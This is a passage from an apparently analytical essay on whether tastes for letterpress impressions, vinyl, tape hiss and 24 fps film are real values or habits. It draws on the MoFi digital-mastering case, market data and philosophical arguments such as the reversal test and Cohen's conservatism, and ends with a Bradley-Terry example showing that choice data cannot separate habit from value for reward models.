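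The dent may also appeal as a sign of handwork. Dixon quotes the designer Juliet Shen, who in 2007 attributed part of the revival to the pleasure of making an object that bears "the indelible traces of its making". But the dent is no longer reliable evidence of handwork, because a designer can lay out an invitation on a computer and order a polymer plate without anyone setting type by hand. One Briar Press printer gets the best result by printing at the correct light pressure, letting the ink dry, and running the sheet through again without ink, which adds what was once a by-product of printing as a decoration.

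A client who learned this and still wanted the dent would probably like how it looks and feels. One who lost interest would have been paying for handwork, or for what they thought was handwork. A client might also want an invitation that looks expensive. Dixon observes that sellers can charge more for letterpress, even when they could print the same thing just as easily another way.

### Experiments on handmade goods

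Researchers can test the appeal of handwork by changing only what they tell people about a product. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer did this in *The Handmade Effect* (2015), a set of four studies that compared products described as handmade with others described as machine-made. People found the "handmade" products more attractive, and an important reason was that they saw them as containing love. This explanation held up when the researchers accounted for perceived effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride.

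Buyers' preference for handmade goods depended on why they were buying. They were more inclined to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. This may help explain why deep impressions are so popular for wedding invitations. It is also evidence against the idea that handwork appeals to people because of a general liking for its texture, since the texture would feel the same whoever received the gift.

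Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, found that people also use effort as a clue to quality. Participants rated a poem after reading that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it, and those told 18 hours rated it higher. In an experiment with a suit of armor, the stated effort influenced ratings more when the quality was hard to judge.

These results support two reasons for caring about *provenance*, meaning where a thing came from and how it was made. A person may care about handwork for its own sake, as with a gift that expresses love, or may treat it as evidence of quality. If handwork matters only as evidence, a better way of judging quality should make it irrelevant.

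### Records bought by people who grew up without them

Vinyl records are the largest current market for an old sound technology. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026), from the American record industry's trade association, puts US wholesale revenue from vinyl in 2025 at $1.04 billion, for 46.8 million records. It was the nineteenth year of growth. RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026) gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

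| Format | Units sold (millions) | Wholesale revenue ($ millions) | Change in revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl | 26.5 | 543.8 | +17.7% |
| CD | 17.5 | 171.1 | +58.6% |
| All streaming | n/a | 4,890.7 | +4.7% |

Vinyl brought in about 9% of recorded-music revenue and streaming about 82%. People who buy records seldom give up streaming. Fortune (2026) quotes a woman who pays for digital services and then pays again "to indulge the young generation" with record and CD players, so the players reflect young people's taste rather than hers.

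CD sales are also rising, which suggests that analog sound is not the whole attraction of physical music, since CDs don't have it. But the rate of the CD recovery is uncertain. Krinsky (2026), in *CD Sales Growth Outpaced Vinyl in the First Half of 2026*, cites figures from the data company Luminate that show CD units up 16% and vinyl up only 2.4%. The RIAA counts wholesale trade, so part of the difference between its figures and Luminate's may be stock that shops had yet to sell. An album by the Korean group BTS also accounted for much of the rise. According to Sound Matters' *The Physical Music Revival Is No Longer Just About Vinyl*, CD sales would have risen 6.7% without K-pop.

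Sound Matters also reports Luminate's finding that about half of the Gen Z and millennial Americans who had bought a CD did not own a CD player. Those buyers may want a souvenir of an artist or something to put on a shelf.

Many vinyl buyers are young. YPulse's *Gen Z is driving the vinyl revival* (2025) cites a Futuresource Consulting survey in which about 60% of Gen Z said they bought vinyl. This generation was in its late twenties at most and had grown up with MP3s and streaming. The same survey found that 40% of US record buyers of all ages owned no turntable. Among Gen Z buyers, 56% said that vinyl's aesthetic attracted them and 37% used records as home decoration.

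The Vinyl Alliance, an industry group, got different results when it surveyed people who considered themselves vinyl fans. It surveyed 1,100 people aged 13 to 28, 552 millennials and 500 members of Generation X (Taylor, 2025, *Gen Z music fans are fuelling vinyl resurgence*). In the youngest group, 80% owned a record player and 87% called high-quality sound a key factor in their home setup. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because committed fans are more likely than casual buyers to own a player. The Vinyl Alliance also has an interest in favorable results, and neither survey shows what share of all records young people buy.

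People in their twenties can't be buying records out of nostalgia for their own youth, and most probably aren't buying them because they spent years listening to vinyl at home. They could still have picked up a liking for the sound from a parent's collection or from the crackle that producers add to new songs. They also aren't mainly buying old music. Dork's *Vinyl sales in the UK reach their highest point* reports that seven of Britain's ten best-selling vinyl albums of 2025 were new releases, led by Taylor Swift's.

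Fashion and fandom could account for much of this. Music Week's *RIAA* reports that the same Swift album sold about 1.6 million vinyl copies in the US, or roughly one in every 29 records sold there in 2025. People who buy it to support Swift, display the cover or complete a collection add to vinyl sales whatever they think of the sound. Many buyers never play the records, so a developer couldn't infer from the sales figures that young people want surface noise in their streamed music.

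### A digital step in analog records

Some buyers do care a great deal about analog sound, and the American label Mobile Fidelity, known as MoFi, sold them records, some for $100 or more. It reissued classic albums under the names "Original Master Recording" and "Ultradisc One-Step", and customers believed its engineers cut these records directly from the original analog tapes. Audioholics' *Mobile Fidelity's Digital Vinyl Debacle* (2022) reports that in 2011 MoFi began copying the tapes into a digital format, Direct Stream Digital (DSD), and cutting records from the copies. By the end of that year it was doing so for 60% of its vinyl releases. In October 2020 its customer service department still told a buyer that the process involved no conversion from analog to digital.

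Reviewers who disliked digital sound praised records made from digital copies. Michael Fremer, a prominent advocate of analog, wrote in 2016 that MoFi's reissue of Santana's *Abraxas* might be the best record he had ever heard, and listed the ways it resembled tape. MoFi later confirmed that it had made the reissue from a digital copy.

The size of one release helped raise suspicions that MoFi was using digital files. The company announced 40,000 copies of Michael Jackson's *Thriller* made by its One-Step process, in which each metal stamper wears out after about a thousand records and the engineers must then cut a new master disc. To cut the discs directly from the tape, they would have had to play it at least 40 times, and Sony guarded that tape closely. In July 2022 Mike Esposito, who owns a record shop in Phoenix, published a video saying that MoFi used digital files, and the company's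 engineers confirmed this to him a week later.

For more than a decade, people who believed they could hear digital processing had listened to it without knowing. This resembled a blind test, except that listeners had no all-analog version from the same tape and engineers for comparison, and the records were falsely labeled rather than unlabeled. If people rate chocolate more highly when they think the brand is old, they may rate a record more highly when they think it is analog.

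The digital step also had very high resolution. *The MoFi Mess* (Valin, 2022) gives the DSD rate for the One-Step records as 11.28 MHz. DSD stores one bit at a time, so this is about 11.28 million bits per second for each channel, or 16 times as many as a CD uses. Such a copy is, unsurprisingly, harder to detect than a 128 kbps MP3. It would also have preserved the effects of the original tape, including the hiss and the gentle distortion that Robjohns associates with warmth. Cutting and playing the vinyl record then added more of these effects. The praise for these records is good evidence that a digital copy can carry the analog qualities people like, but it doesn't show that people fail to hear or enjoy those qualities.

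Fremer denies that the episode proves him wrong. He says he can hear a digital source 90% of the time and that he gave many MoFi records bad reviews, though he blamed the tonal balance and never suspected digital copying. In February 2022 he had readers compare MoFi's version of Carole King's *Tapestry* with the original release without knowing which was which. Only 37% of the 719 respondents preferred MoFi's. But Fremer had sent them digital recordings of both, so digitization alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing his old reviews of MoFi's digital and all-analog releases would test his claim better, since he wrote them without knowing which releases were digital.

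### Was the taste an illusion?

On one reading, the buyers' taste for all-analog records was an illusion. They paid more because they believed a digital step would spoil the sound, yet they went on enjoying the records after MoFi added one. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023) reports the plaintiffs' statement that audiophiles believe analog recording preserves the full dynamic range, the span from the quietest to the loudest sound, while digital recording limits it. This belief is a factual claim about sound, so it could be false. Jim Davis, MoFi's owner, told an interviewer that the company had tried making analog copies and rejected them because they added noise.

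On the other reading, the buyers cared how MoFi made the records, and the company wronged them no matter how good the records sounded. Someone who buys free-range eggs for the sake of the hens has reason to complain if the eggs came from caged hens, even if they taste the same. Fremer took this view when he said that buyers are "entitled to know what they're buying".

One customer's reaction fits either reading. The Washington Post's *How a Phoenix record store owner set the audiophile world on fire* quotes a man who would never have ordered a MoFi record if he had known about the digital master. He may have thought that digital copies sound worse, or he may have wanted an unbroken analog chain for its own sake. Asking him whether he would still pay more for an all-analog record if he were convinced that he couldn't hear the difference would help separate the two. If he would, he prefers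 the provenance itself, and if he stands by that preference after reflection, it meets the earlier definition of a value. If he wouldn't, he valued good sound and was mistaken about how to get it.

The legal outcome doesn't settle the matter. Buyers sued, and the settlement had no upper limit, although press reports such as that of Exclaim! described it as $25 million. The cost depended on what some 40,000 customers chose. They could return a record for a full refund, or keep it and take either 5% of the price in cash or a coupon for 10%. The plaintiffs' lawyer estimated the total at $1.67 million if everyone took the cash and $33 million if everyone returned everything. The court gave final approval in December 2023, according to PacerMonitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing, according to Top Class Actions.

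Even an exact count of refunds would show little about whether buyers cared more about provenance or sound, because most of the records were worth more secondhand than they had cost new. Suppose a record cost $42 and now resells for $60. Returning it brings $42, while keeping it, taking the $2.10 in cash and selling it later brings about $62. Even a buyer who never wanted to hear the record again would do better not to return it. eCoustics' *Mobile Fidelity Sound Lab Class Action Lawsuit Settled* adds that finding old receipts might not be worth the trouble. Rt66indierock (2023), an anonymous poster on an audiophile forum, thought that a few hundred buyers got their money back, but gave no source.

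Resale prices are no clearer. At least some of the records seemed to have gained value after the news came out, and Davis said sales had risen, which could mean that buyers cared mainly about the sound. But the evidence on value was asking prices on the resale site Discogs, and both it and the sales claim came from people defending the settlement. Publicity may also have attracted new buyers while old ones left. Some collectors may care about neither the sound nor the process, and buy a record because they expect other people to want it later.

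The original prices also can't show what buyers would pay for an analog process alone. Customers who opposed the settlement compared MoFi's basic records, at about $30, with its Original Master Recordings at $42.16 and One-Steps at $120.59, and attributed the whole difference to the false analog claim. The court called this nonsensical because the more expensive records also had heavier vinyl, better packaging and a costlier manufacturing process. An experimenter could sell the same pressing in the same box with two truthful accounts of how the company made it, but MoFi never offered buyers that choice.

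A reward model that receives only audio can't learn that a buyer cares how a recording was made. Suppose two recordings contain exactly the same sound, but one comes from an all-analog process and the other from a digital copy. The model must give them equal rewards and so predict an even split, while a buyer who knows which is which and cares about the process might choose the analog one every time. More votes won't correct the error unless the developer also gives the model information about how each recording was made. That information has to be true, or the system will learn to satisfy such buyers with a label alone, as MoFi did.

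## Philosophical arguments about preferences with accidental origins

Suppose the woman with her grandfather's cassette learns that she likes hiss only because tape makers in the 1970s could not get rid of it. Experiments and sales records can at best establish this kind of cause. Whether the discovery gives her a reason to care less about the hiss is a philosophical question, which philosophers have mostly discussed using other examples, such as human intelligence, careers and Oxford colleges.

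### The debunking argument

A *debunking argument* discredits an attitude by explaining where it came from. For the cassette, it might run like this:

1. She likes hiss because the tapes she grew up with had it.
2. The tapes had it because of the limits of the equipment. Nobody put it there to improve the sound.
3. If engineers had eliminated hiss before she was born, she would have grown up liking recordings without it.
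4. So her liking is no evidence that hiss makes a recording better, and she should ignore it.

Premise 3 is often believable. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than the rest. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Unless the two groups differed in some other way, many of these customers would have wanted the other service if they had been the ones living with it.

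The first half of the conclusion follows well enough. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the temperature, even when it happens to be right, because it would have shown 20 anyway. If the woman would have liked any background sound she grew up with, her liking for hiss is no evidence of its merits either, and she could no longer cite it as proof that hiss makes a voice easier to follow.

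The second half doesn't follow, because liking a sound is not a claim that could be false. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, borrows Derek Parfit's distinction between liking something and wanting it. Nobody needs a reason to find the sound of rain calming or to like the bitterness of beer, but a person who finds rain calming has a reason to want to hear it. Tape hiss is a lot like rain, and the woman can want it on her tape without believing anything about its merits.

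Nebel also warns against the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a practice today only by how it began. Suppose legislators chose arbitrarily to make Britain drive on the left. A genie now offers to switch the country to the right without expense or disruption, with the signs reversed and every driver waking up with memories of driving on the right. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left. Nebel agrees that this lack of a reason needs explaining, but denies that the arbitrary choice explains it. If the legislators had chosen the left out of superstition, the choice would not have been arbitrary, but there would be no more reason to keep it. The question is whether there is any reason to prefer the left now. Some people enjoy hiss for its own sake, but hardly anyone enjoys driving on the left in that way.

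The debunking argument also applies to far too much. People owe their native language and favorite childhood food to accidents of birth, and the taste for fidelity has a history too, as Kirk's experiment showed. A debunker can reply that some histories are better than others. Someone who tires of Kinkade's paintings after many viewings, but not of Millais's, seems to be responding to the paintings. A listener who would have come to like any noise isn't responding to anything special about hiss. This narrower argument is more convincing, but it only undermines the listener's claim to have discovered something good in hiss, not her enjoyment of it.

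### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord examined judgments about what would be better for everyone. Their main example was a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many critics thought its consequences would be bad, and Bostrom and Ord suspected that some of these critics favored the present level of intelligence merely because it was the present one. They count a preference as status quo bias only if it is irrational, which is stricter than the usual definition.

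Their *reversal test* applies to people who think that changing some parameter would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test is that a parameter with many possible values usually has few *local optima*, values from which a small move either way makes things worse. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, and anyone who thinks it is should be able to give a reason.

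Bostrom and Ord do not apply the test to what people like. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave each student either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered a swap. About 90% kept their gift, although by chance about half should have received the one they liked less. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which would make keeping them reasonable. A filmgoer who says "I enjoy films more at 24 frames per second" may be reporting a similar attachment, but one who says that cinema as a whole would be worse at 48 is making a judgment, to which the test applies.

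In the earlier example of an actor crossing a cinema screen, lowering the frame rate from 24 to 12 fps doubles the jump between frames from about 21 cm to about 42 cm. Nearly everyone would call that worse. Raising the rate to 48 fps shrinks the jump to about 10 cm, and the filmgoer calls that worse too, because it looks like cheap television. He is therefore committed to a best rate somewhere between 12 and 48 fps.

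This is a weaker commitment than it sounds. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The best rate might be 30 or 36 frames per second. A sharper test would ask about 22 and 26. If the filmgoer doesn't object to 26, he is defending low frame rates in general rather than 24 in particular.

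The demands of early soundtracks and the price of film stock explain why filmmakers chose 24 frames per second, but they are no longer reasons to keep it. Bostrom and Ord discuss four better ways to defend an existing level of intelligence, and each has a counterpart for film's frame rate.

The first is evolution. Natural selection may have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, but Bostrom and Ord accept such an argument only under strict conditions. The trait must do the same job now as in the past, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must have had time to find the best value, and what it selected for must match what is good for people. Frame rate fails at least two of these conditions. Film stock no longer limits the choice, and studios in the 1920s wanted an affordable rate, which need not be the most attractive one.

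Filmmakers did, however, adapt nearly everything else to 24 fps, including costumes, make-up and the speed of camera movements. With all of that held fixed, 24 fps may well be a local optimum. That is a reason to keep it for films made in the established style, but not for a film whose director designed the sets and camera movements for 48 fps from the start.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raises a related objection to the whole approach, rejecting the idea that a human being is a collection of parameters that someone could optimize separately. The objection fits film well, whether or not it works against enhancing intelligence, because changing the frame rate alters how the lighting, acting and props look. A defender of the test can respond by comparing whole styles of filmmaking instead of single numbers, but styles don't lie on a scale, so there is no opposite direction to consider.

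The second defense is the cost of changing. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord point out that a transition happens once, while its benefits are permanent. If cinema doubled its frame rate, new projectors would be a one-time cost, but storing the extra frames and adding visual effects to them would make every film more expensive.

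The third defense is risk, but it is weak here because a studio can release one film at 48 fps and go back to 24 for the next. The fourth is the view that only benefits to existing people count. Today's audiences might lose something they love at 48 fps, while people who grew up with it would never miss 24. An argument for 24 based only on what current audiences enjoy therefore weakens as new audiences replace them.

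### How habit affects the test

Habit complicates the claim that an existing value is unlikely to be a local optimum. If viewers come to like whatever they are used to, the optimum moves toward the existing value. A simple model shows how. Let x count doublings from 24 fps, so that 12 is −1 and 48 is +1, and let h be the rate a viewer is used to on the same scale. Then

enjoyment = s·x − k·|x − h|

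where s is what a viewer gains from each doubling once it is familiar, and k is the penalty for each doubling away from the familiar rate. With s at 2 and k at 3, the model gives these scores:

| | 12 fps | 24 fps | 48 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer used to 24 fps | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Viewer used to the rate shown | −2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, both changes make things worse, and the filmgoer can correctly explain this by saying that audiences are used to 24. The same would hold for any other familiar rate as long as k is larger than s, so there is no coincidence to explain. But the second row shows that audiences would end up better off at 48. Their habit would make the switch unpleasant at first, which has to be weighed against a lasting gain, and Kirk's results suggest that the unpleasantness could lessen within weeks.

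If s were zero, audiences would gain nothing from switching, and newcomers would have no reason to choose 24 either. If s were negative, 24 really would be better than 48. If the viewers who preferred 48 fps in the 3D experiments were used to 24, they chose 48 despite the penalty for unfamiliarity, which in this model means that s was larger than k for those clips. People who reject 48 at first sight don't provide similar evidence about s, because the penalty alone could explain their reaction.

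### Who has to give reasons

Nordmann also objects to how the test assigns the burden of proof. Ordinarily, people who want a change must show that it would solve some problem. Under the reversal test, people who see no need for a speculative technology must prove that they are not biased. He compares this to creationists who want equal standing for their doctrine unless biologists can prove evolution absolutely. Clarke (2016) rejects the comparison in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*. Creationists avoid a huge body of evidence, and he sees no comparable evidence against enhancement that Bostrom and Ord are avoiding.

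The burden of proof matters less for frame rates than for imaginary technologies, since anyone can film a scene at 48 fps and look at it. What the change would involve matters more. A director who wants to shoot one film at 48 fps takes nothing from anyone, but a company that wants to convert every old film to 48 fps should have to justify that, whether or not its critics can defend 24 fps.

Clarke argues that the original account of the test leaves the burden it imposes unclear, misses one way of meeting that burden, and overestimates how often the test is useful. He is also wary of guessing what people would conclude without their biases, because many biases affect ordinary reasoning, often in conflicting ways. Someone who buys a new television may overrate its smooth picture because it is new. Removing only the bias toward 24 frames per second could leave that buyer further from a sound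 judgment.

The paper *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* adds that people can be right to keep something even when they can't say why. The woman with the cassette could say only that the clean version sounded wrong, but she might have been hearing damage to the voice. Bostrom and Ord can accept this, since they treat a missing reason as grounds for suspicion, not proof. A developer who finds no stated reason should therefore look for an unstated one before concluding that the preference is a bias.

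### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to deal with costs and risks that are hard to add up. Suppose people think that both raising and lowering a parameter would be bad, and some natural factor is about to push it one way. Would it be good to cancel the effect with an intervention? If so, suppose the natural factor later starts to disappear. Would it then be good to undo the intervention? If not, there is a strong initial case that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor.

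Their own story is about poisoned water. The middle column of this table follows it, and the last column does the same for film.

| Stage | Intelligence | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Something lowers the level | A chemical in the water causes mild brain damage | A fault in every projector drops every second frame, so films appear at 12 fps |
| People restore it | Gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by the same amount | Studios shoot at 48 fps, so audiences see 24 |
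| The cause disappears | The chemical is about to leave the water | Projectors without the fault are about to arrive |
| The final question | Should people find a way to lower their intelligence again? | Should studios go back to shooting at 24 fps? |

Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water just to keep intelligence at its old level. If people leave the water alone, they end up with enhanced intelligence, the same result as using the therapy if there had never been any poison. Anyone who welcomes that outcome has little reason to oppose the therapy in the first place.

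In the film version, by contrast, many directors would go back to 24 fps without hesitation. This would not be absurd, especially since it halves the number of frames they have to store. Bostrom and Ord allow for such cases. If some factor were about to make everyone shorter, people might reasonably take growth hormone. They might also reasonably stop once the factor vanished, because being four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and wouldn't suit existing clothes and buildings.

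A director who would go back to 24 fps isn't just favoring the default, which is 48 in the final stage, but could still be acting from habit. Everyone in the story has watched 24 fps throughout, first from the old projectors and then, thanks to the studios, from the faulty ones. The double reversal test keeps experience constant, so it can't detect a preference that comes from experience.

We can fix this by changing the story so that a quirk in the new projectors forces every film to run at 48 fps for ten years before engineers repair it. People who still want 24 fps after a decade without it have a much better claim to prefer it for what it is. Some might want it only for dreams or flashbacks, which would show that they like it as an effect but don't need it as the standard.

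According to Clarke, no philosopher seemed to have applied the double test in print by 2016, although Nordmann and Christian Weidemann had criticized it. When the test is applied to a taste, its main weakness may be the final question. The intelligence story can rely on almost everyone thinking that deliberately causing brain damage is bad, but there is no comparable agreement about films.

### Sour grapes and learned contentment

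A critic of tape hiss might compare its fans to people who have learned to put up with too little. An *adaptive preference* is one shaped by what was available to the person. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't set out to change his mind, from a person who deliberately learns to want what is available.

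The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with more serious cases, such as "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife", who may scale down their wants to cope. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, a housewife who had come to accept her domination would need no help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum shared this concern about women who had adjusted to deprivation, but she thought adjusting is often sensible. Her example is a short child who hopes to become the world's best basketball player. Adults may be right to steer the child toward another ambition.

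Nebel explains why the housewife's preference should not decide what is good for her. Domination has features that give her reasons not to want it, whatever she has come to prefer. We can know this without tracing the history of her preference, so the objection to domination is not only about how that preference formed. A preference for background hiss may have formed in a similar way, but hiss has no such features in ordinary listening. It restricts no one's freedom, and a listener who enjoys it is not missing anything she needs.

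The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a harder example, in which neither option is bad. Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer, fails, and turns to painting. To avoid regret, she deliberately changes her preferences and now prefers the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Dorsey denies that being a great painter is now better for her than being a great dancer would have been. He proposes that what is better for a person can't depend on which option is more likely to happen.

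Nebel thinks this rule is too strong. It may be better for Americans to keep their old units of measurement, but only because they already use them. He also doubts that people should judge their lives from a standpoint that ignores everything they care about. A philosopher with little interest in sport gains nothing from learning that he would have loved being a basketball star if he had been a very different person.

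He does agree with Dorsey that the usefulness of adjusting to something proves little about the thing itself. In 1978 most people couldn't get their family recordings without hiss, so learning to like the hiss was good for them. That benefit came from having the preference and doesn't show that hiss was better than silence, just as the comfort of a belief is not evidence that it is true.

Several checks that make sense for Sen's cases also make sense for hiss. The simplest is to make the alternative easily available and see whether people choose it. A listener who takes the clean version as soon as it is free and easy to use never had much of a taste for hiss. It also matters whether the person has tried the alternative or only heard about it, and whether somebody else profits from their contentment. If a streaming company saves money on compressed audio, for instance, there is more reason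 to question its customers' fondness for compression.

We can object to domination by appealing to freedom or health, but we usually have no independent standard for calling hiss bad. Sometimes we do. Suppose a man with hearing loss has used a noisy telephone for so long that he says he likes it, but he misses half of what his doctor tells him. His preference is much closer to the housewife's than to that of the woman with the cassette. A developer should at least offer him a clearer line and tell him what he has been missing.

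### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave defenders of old technology a positive argument, whereas the arguments so far only answer objections. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value a thing for being the particular thing it is, or for their special relation to it, and not only for the amount of value in it. Cohen also thinks people should simply accept some things as given.

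Nebel illustrates the first idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as wonderful, Job has every reason to wish the first ten had lived. Cohen claims that paintings, colleges and traditions deserve a weaker form of the same loyalty.

How much weaker is unclear. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an earlier draft in which Cohen declines to say how far practice should honor this truth when it conflicts with others. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that later included Cohen's essay, puts the idea into a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight x gets for existing, then replacement is justified only when

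y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a master tape is worth 8, and Δ is 2. An archive should not destroy it to make room for something worth 9, but it may do so for something worth 11.

Cohen's view differs from status quo bias because Cohen defends keeping only things that have value, while a person with the bias would also cling to a worthless arrangement. The two also differ when nothing exists yet. If a country had no cinemas and 48 fps really was better, the country would have no reason under Cohen's view to choose 24 fps, because it would have no tradition to lose.

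The two can still lead to the same choice, and Nebel concludes that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in a parameter can give the kind of explanation the reversal test requires by saying that either change would damage something valuable that exists now. Whether that explanation is enough depends on how much the change would improve things.

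Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases have a simpler explanation. An old object may be more valuable than its replacement because of its historical significance. The cassette was in the room with the grandfather in 1978, and no new file could have been there. If that is why the woman keeps it, she is choosing the more valuable thing, and her choice can be explained without a special rule in favor of what already exists.

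### Does tape hiss qualify?

Cohen's argument is a stronger reason to keep the cassette than to keep the hiss. The cassette is a particular, irreplaceable thing, but making a clean copy doesn't destroy it, so his principle gives no reason to object to the copy. It does give a reason to object when an archive throws away its masters after digitizing them, or when a platform overwrites the only version of a video with a sharpened one.

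Hiss is a kind of sound, not a particular object. But Nebel reads Cohen broadly enough to include practices and traditions, so the practice of shooting at 24 frames per second could qualify. It would need protection only if it were about to disappear. As long as some directors keep shooting at 24, others can shoot at 48 without destroying the practice.

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old formula with New Coke, a sweeter drink that had done much better in blind taste tests. In Nebel's account, customers were angry because the company had withdrawn the old drink, not because they disliked the taste of the new one. Nebel doubts that the original Coke is valuable for its own sake, although he allows that people might see it as part of their culture. The company could have avoided the problem by selling both. Similarly, a system that removes hiss can add a clean version and leave the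 old one where it was.

Cohen's main argument is also hard to apply to hiss, because it covers only things that are valuable in themselves, and engineers regarded hiss as a defect. Quigley's version of the argument, in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), could include hiss. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser that he did not think was especially valuable. Quigley argues that people become attached to things through familiarity, that breaking those attachments hurts, and that the hurt is a reason to keep the things. He adds that people who always look for something better will probably be less happy than those who can be content with what they have.

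This account would justify the woman's affection for hiss even if hiss has no merit. It counts habit as part of the justification, whereas the debunker treated it as a reason to dismiss the preference. But it gives a reason to want hiss only to people who are already attached to it. That reason also fades, because people grieve for what they have lost and then usually become attached to what replaced it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, considers another version, in which some things deserve preservation for their own sake. That is plausible for people and perhaps for works of art, but it is hard to see why we would owe this to a noise.

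Bader raises a problem that matters for technical standards. Once an industry adopts a replacement, the replacement gets the extra weight too, so the industry may have reason not to correct a change it should never have made. Suppose 24 fps is worth 8, a compromise at 30 fps is worth 9.5, and 48 fps is worth 11, with Δ at 2 throughout. Starting from 24, the industry should move to 48, which gains 3, but not to 30, which gains only 1.5. If it moves to 30 by mistake, however, 30 now counts for 11.5, which is more than the 11 for 48, so the industry should stay at 30.

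Cohen could accept this result, since people do build valuable things around flawed standards. But then his principle can't help anyone distinguish a value from a historical accident, because it protects the accident as soon as it has become valuable. Bader also raises the possibility that if existing good things deserve extra loyalty, existing bad ones deserve extra hostility. Replacing a mildly bad thing with a slightly worse one would then count as progress. So anyone who wants to use Cohen's argument to save an artifact must first show that the artifact is good.

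### Standing by a preference after reflection

One way to decide whether a preference is a value or a habit is to let the person who has it judge. *Reflective endorsement* means approving of one's own preference after considering its origin and the alternatives. The definition of value used in this inquiry depends on it, as do proposals for AI systems that would act on what people would want if they knew more.

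Endorsement requires more than saying yes when asked. The woman would need to know that the hiss came from the limits of tape, and to drop any false belief about what it does for the voice. She would also need to have lived with the clean file, since a description is a poor substitute, and to be free to choose either version. Her answer should be much the same a month later. If she still wants the hiss, knowing it's an accident, the debunking argument gives her no new information.

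Information alone may not change her preference, even if it began as a bias. Nebel considers the view that a preference is irrational if a person would lose it with full information and clear thinking. He replies that people often favor the status quo even when they know all the relevant facts about both options. A philosopher could stipulate that the ideally informed person doesn't know which option is the existing one, but then the bias disappears by definition. To justify that stipulation, the philosopher would have to show that it is wrong to care about what exists, which Cohen denies.

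A deeper objection is that habit also shapes reflection. When the woman considers whether hiss is worth keeping, she may ask whether the recording sounds "warm" or "real", but she learned what those words mean from the same tapes. Kirk's students might likewise have judged their new tastes by standards that favored their training, with the wide-range group approving of theirs as more faithful and the narrow-range group approving of theirs as more pleasant. People can also invent reasons when they reflect, as when they said they liked a chocolate bar for its taste, though a line about the brand's age had helped create the liking.

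No one can step outside all their habits to reflect on them. Nebel's point about the philosopher and the basketball star applies here, because if we removed everything that history had shaped in the woman, no one would be left to ask. But she can still test one habit against others. She might care that her brother, who hears poorly, can follow the stories, and that concern did not come from listening to tape hiss. If she still loves the hiss after weighing it against concerns with different origins, her endorsement means more than if she had judged only by how it sounds to her.

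Comparing people with different histories can also help. Suppose people who grew up with tape and people who grew up with clean audio files each spend a few months listening to the other kind of sound, then reflect on what they prefer. If both groups endorse hiss for old family recordings but not for telephone calls, no single habit explains the agreement. If each group endorses what it started with, reflection has probably added little to habit. That would be a reason not to impose either group's taste on the other, though it wouldn't show that anyone is wrong to like what they like.

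Quigley argues that reflection can also do harm, because much of the good in accepting what one has would disappear if people kept checking whether acceptance was worth it. The woman may not want to examine her feelings about her grandfather's voice, and refusing to do so doesn't make them a mere habit. A reasonable criterion would be whether she would stand by her preference if she reflected on it, without requiring her to do so. But someone else then has to predict her answer, and the easiest evidence to collect is her past choices.

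## Whether choice data can separate a value from a habit

A system that must predict what someone would endorse on reflection usually has only a record of that person's choices. Such records are easy to collect, but mathematical work on this problem shows that no number of them is enough to reveal which likings are values. Developers also need assumptions about how people decide, and they can't get those assumptions from the choices themselves.

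### One percentage, three explanations

In an invented example, a listener compares narrow-range and wide-range versions of many recordings and picks the narrow version 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two options equals the log-odds of the choice, so the reward for narrow sound is higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

But habit may also add a bonus to whichever version the listener is used to. In that case

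log-odds of choosing narrow = d + h

where d is the difference in reward apart from habit and h is the habit bonus. The votes determine only the sum, and these three explanations fit them equally well:

| Explanation | d | h | Picks narrow today | If equally used to both | If used to wide instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Nothing but habit | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
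| Habit outweighs a liking for wide sound | −0.5 | 1.35 | 70% | 38% | 14% |

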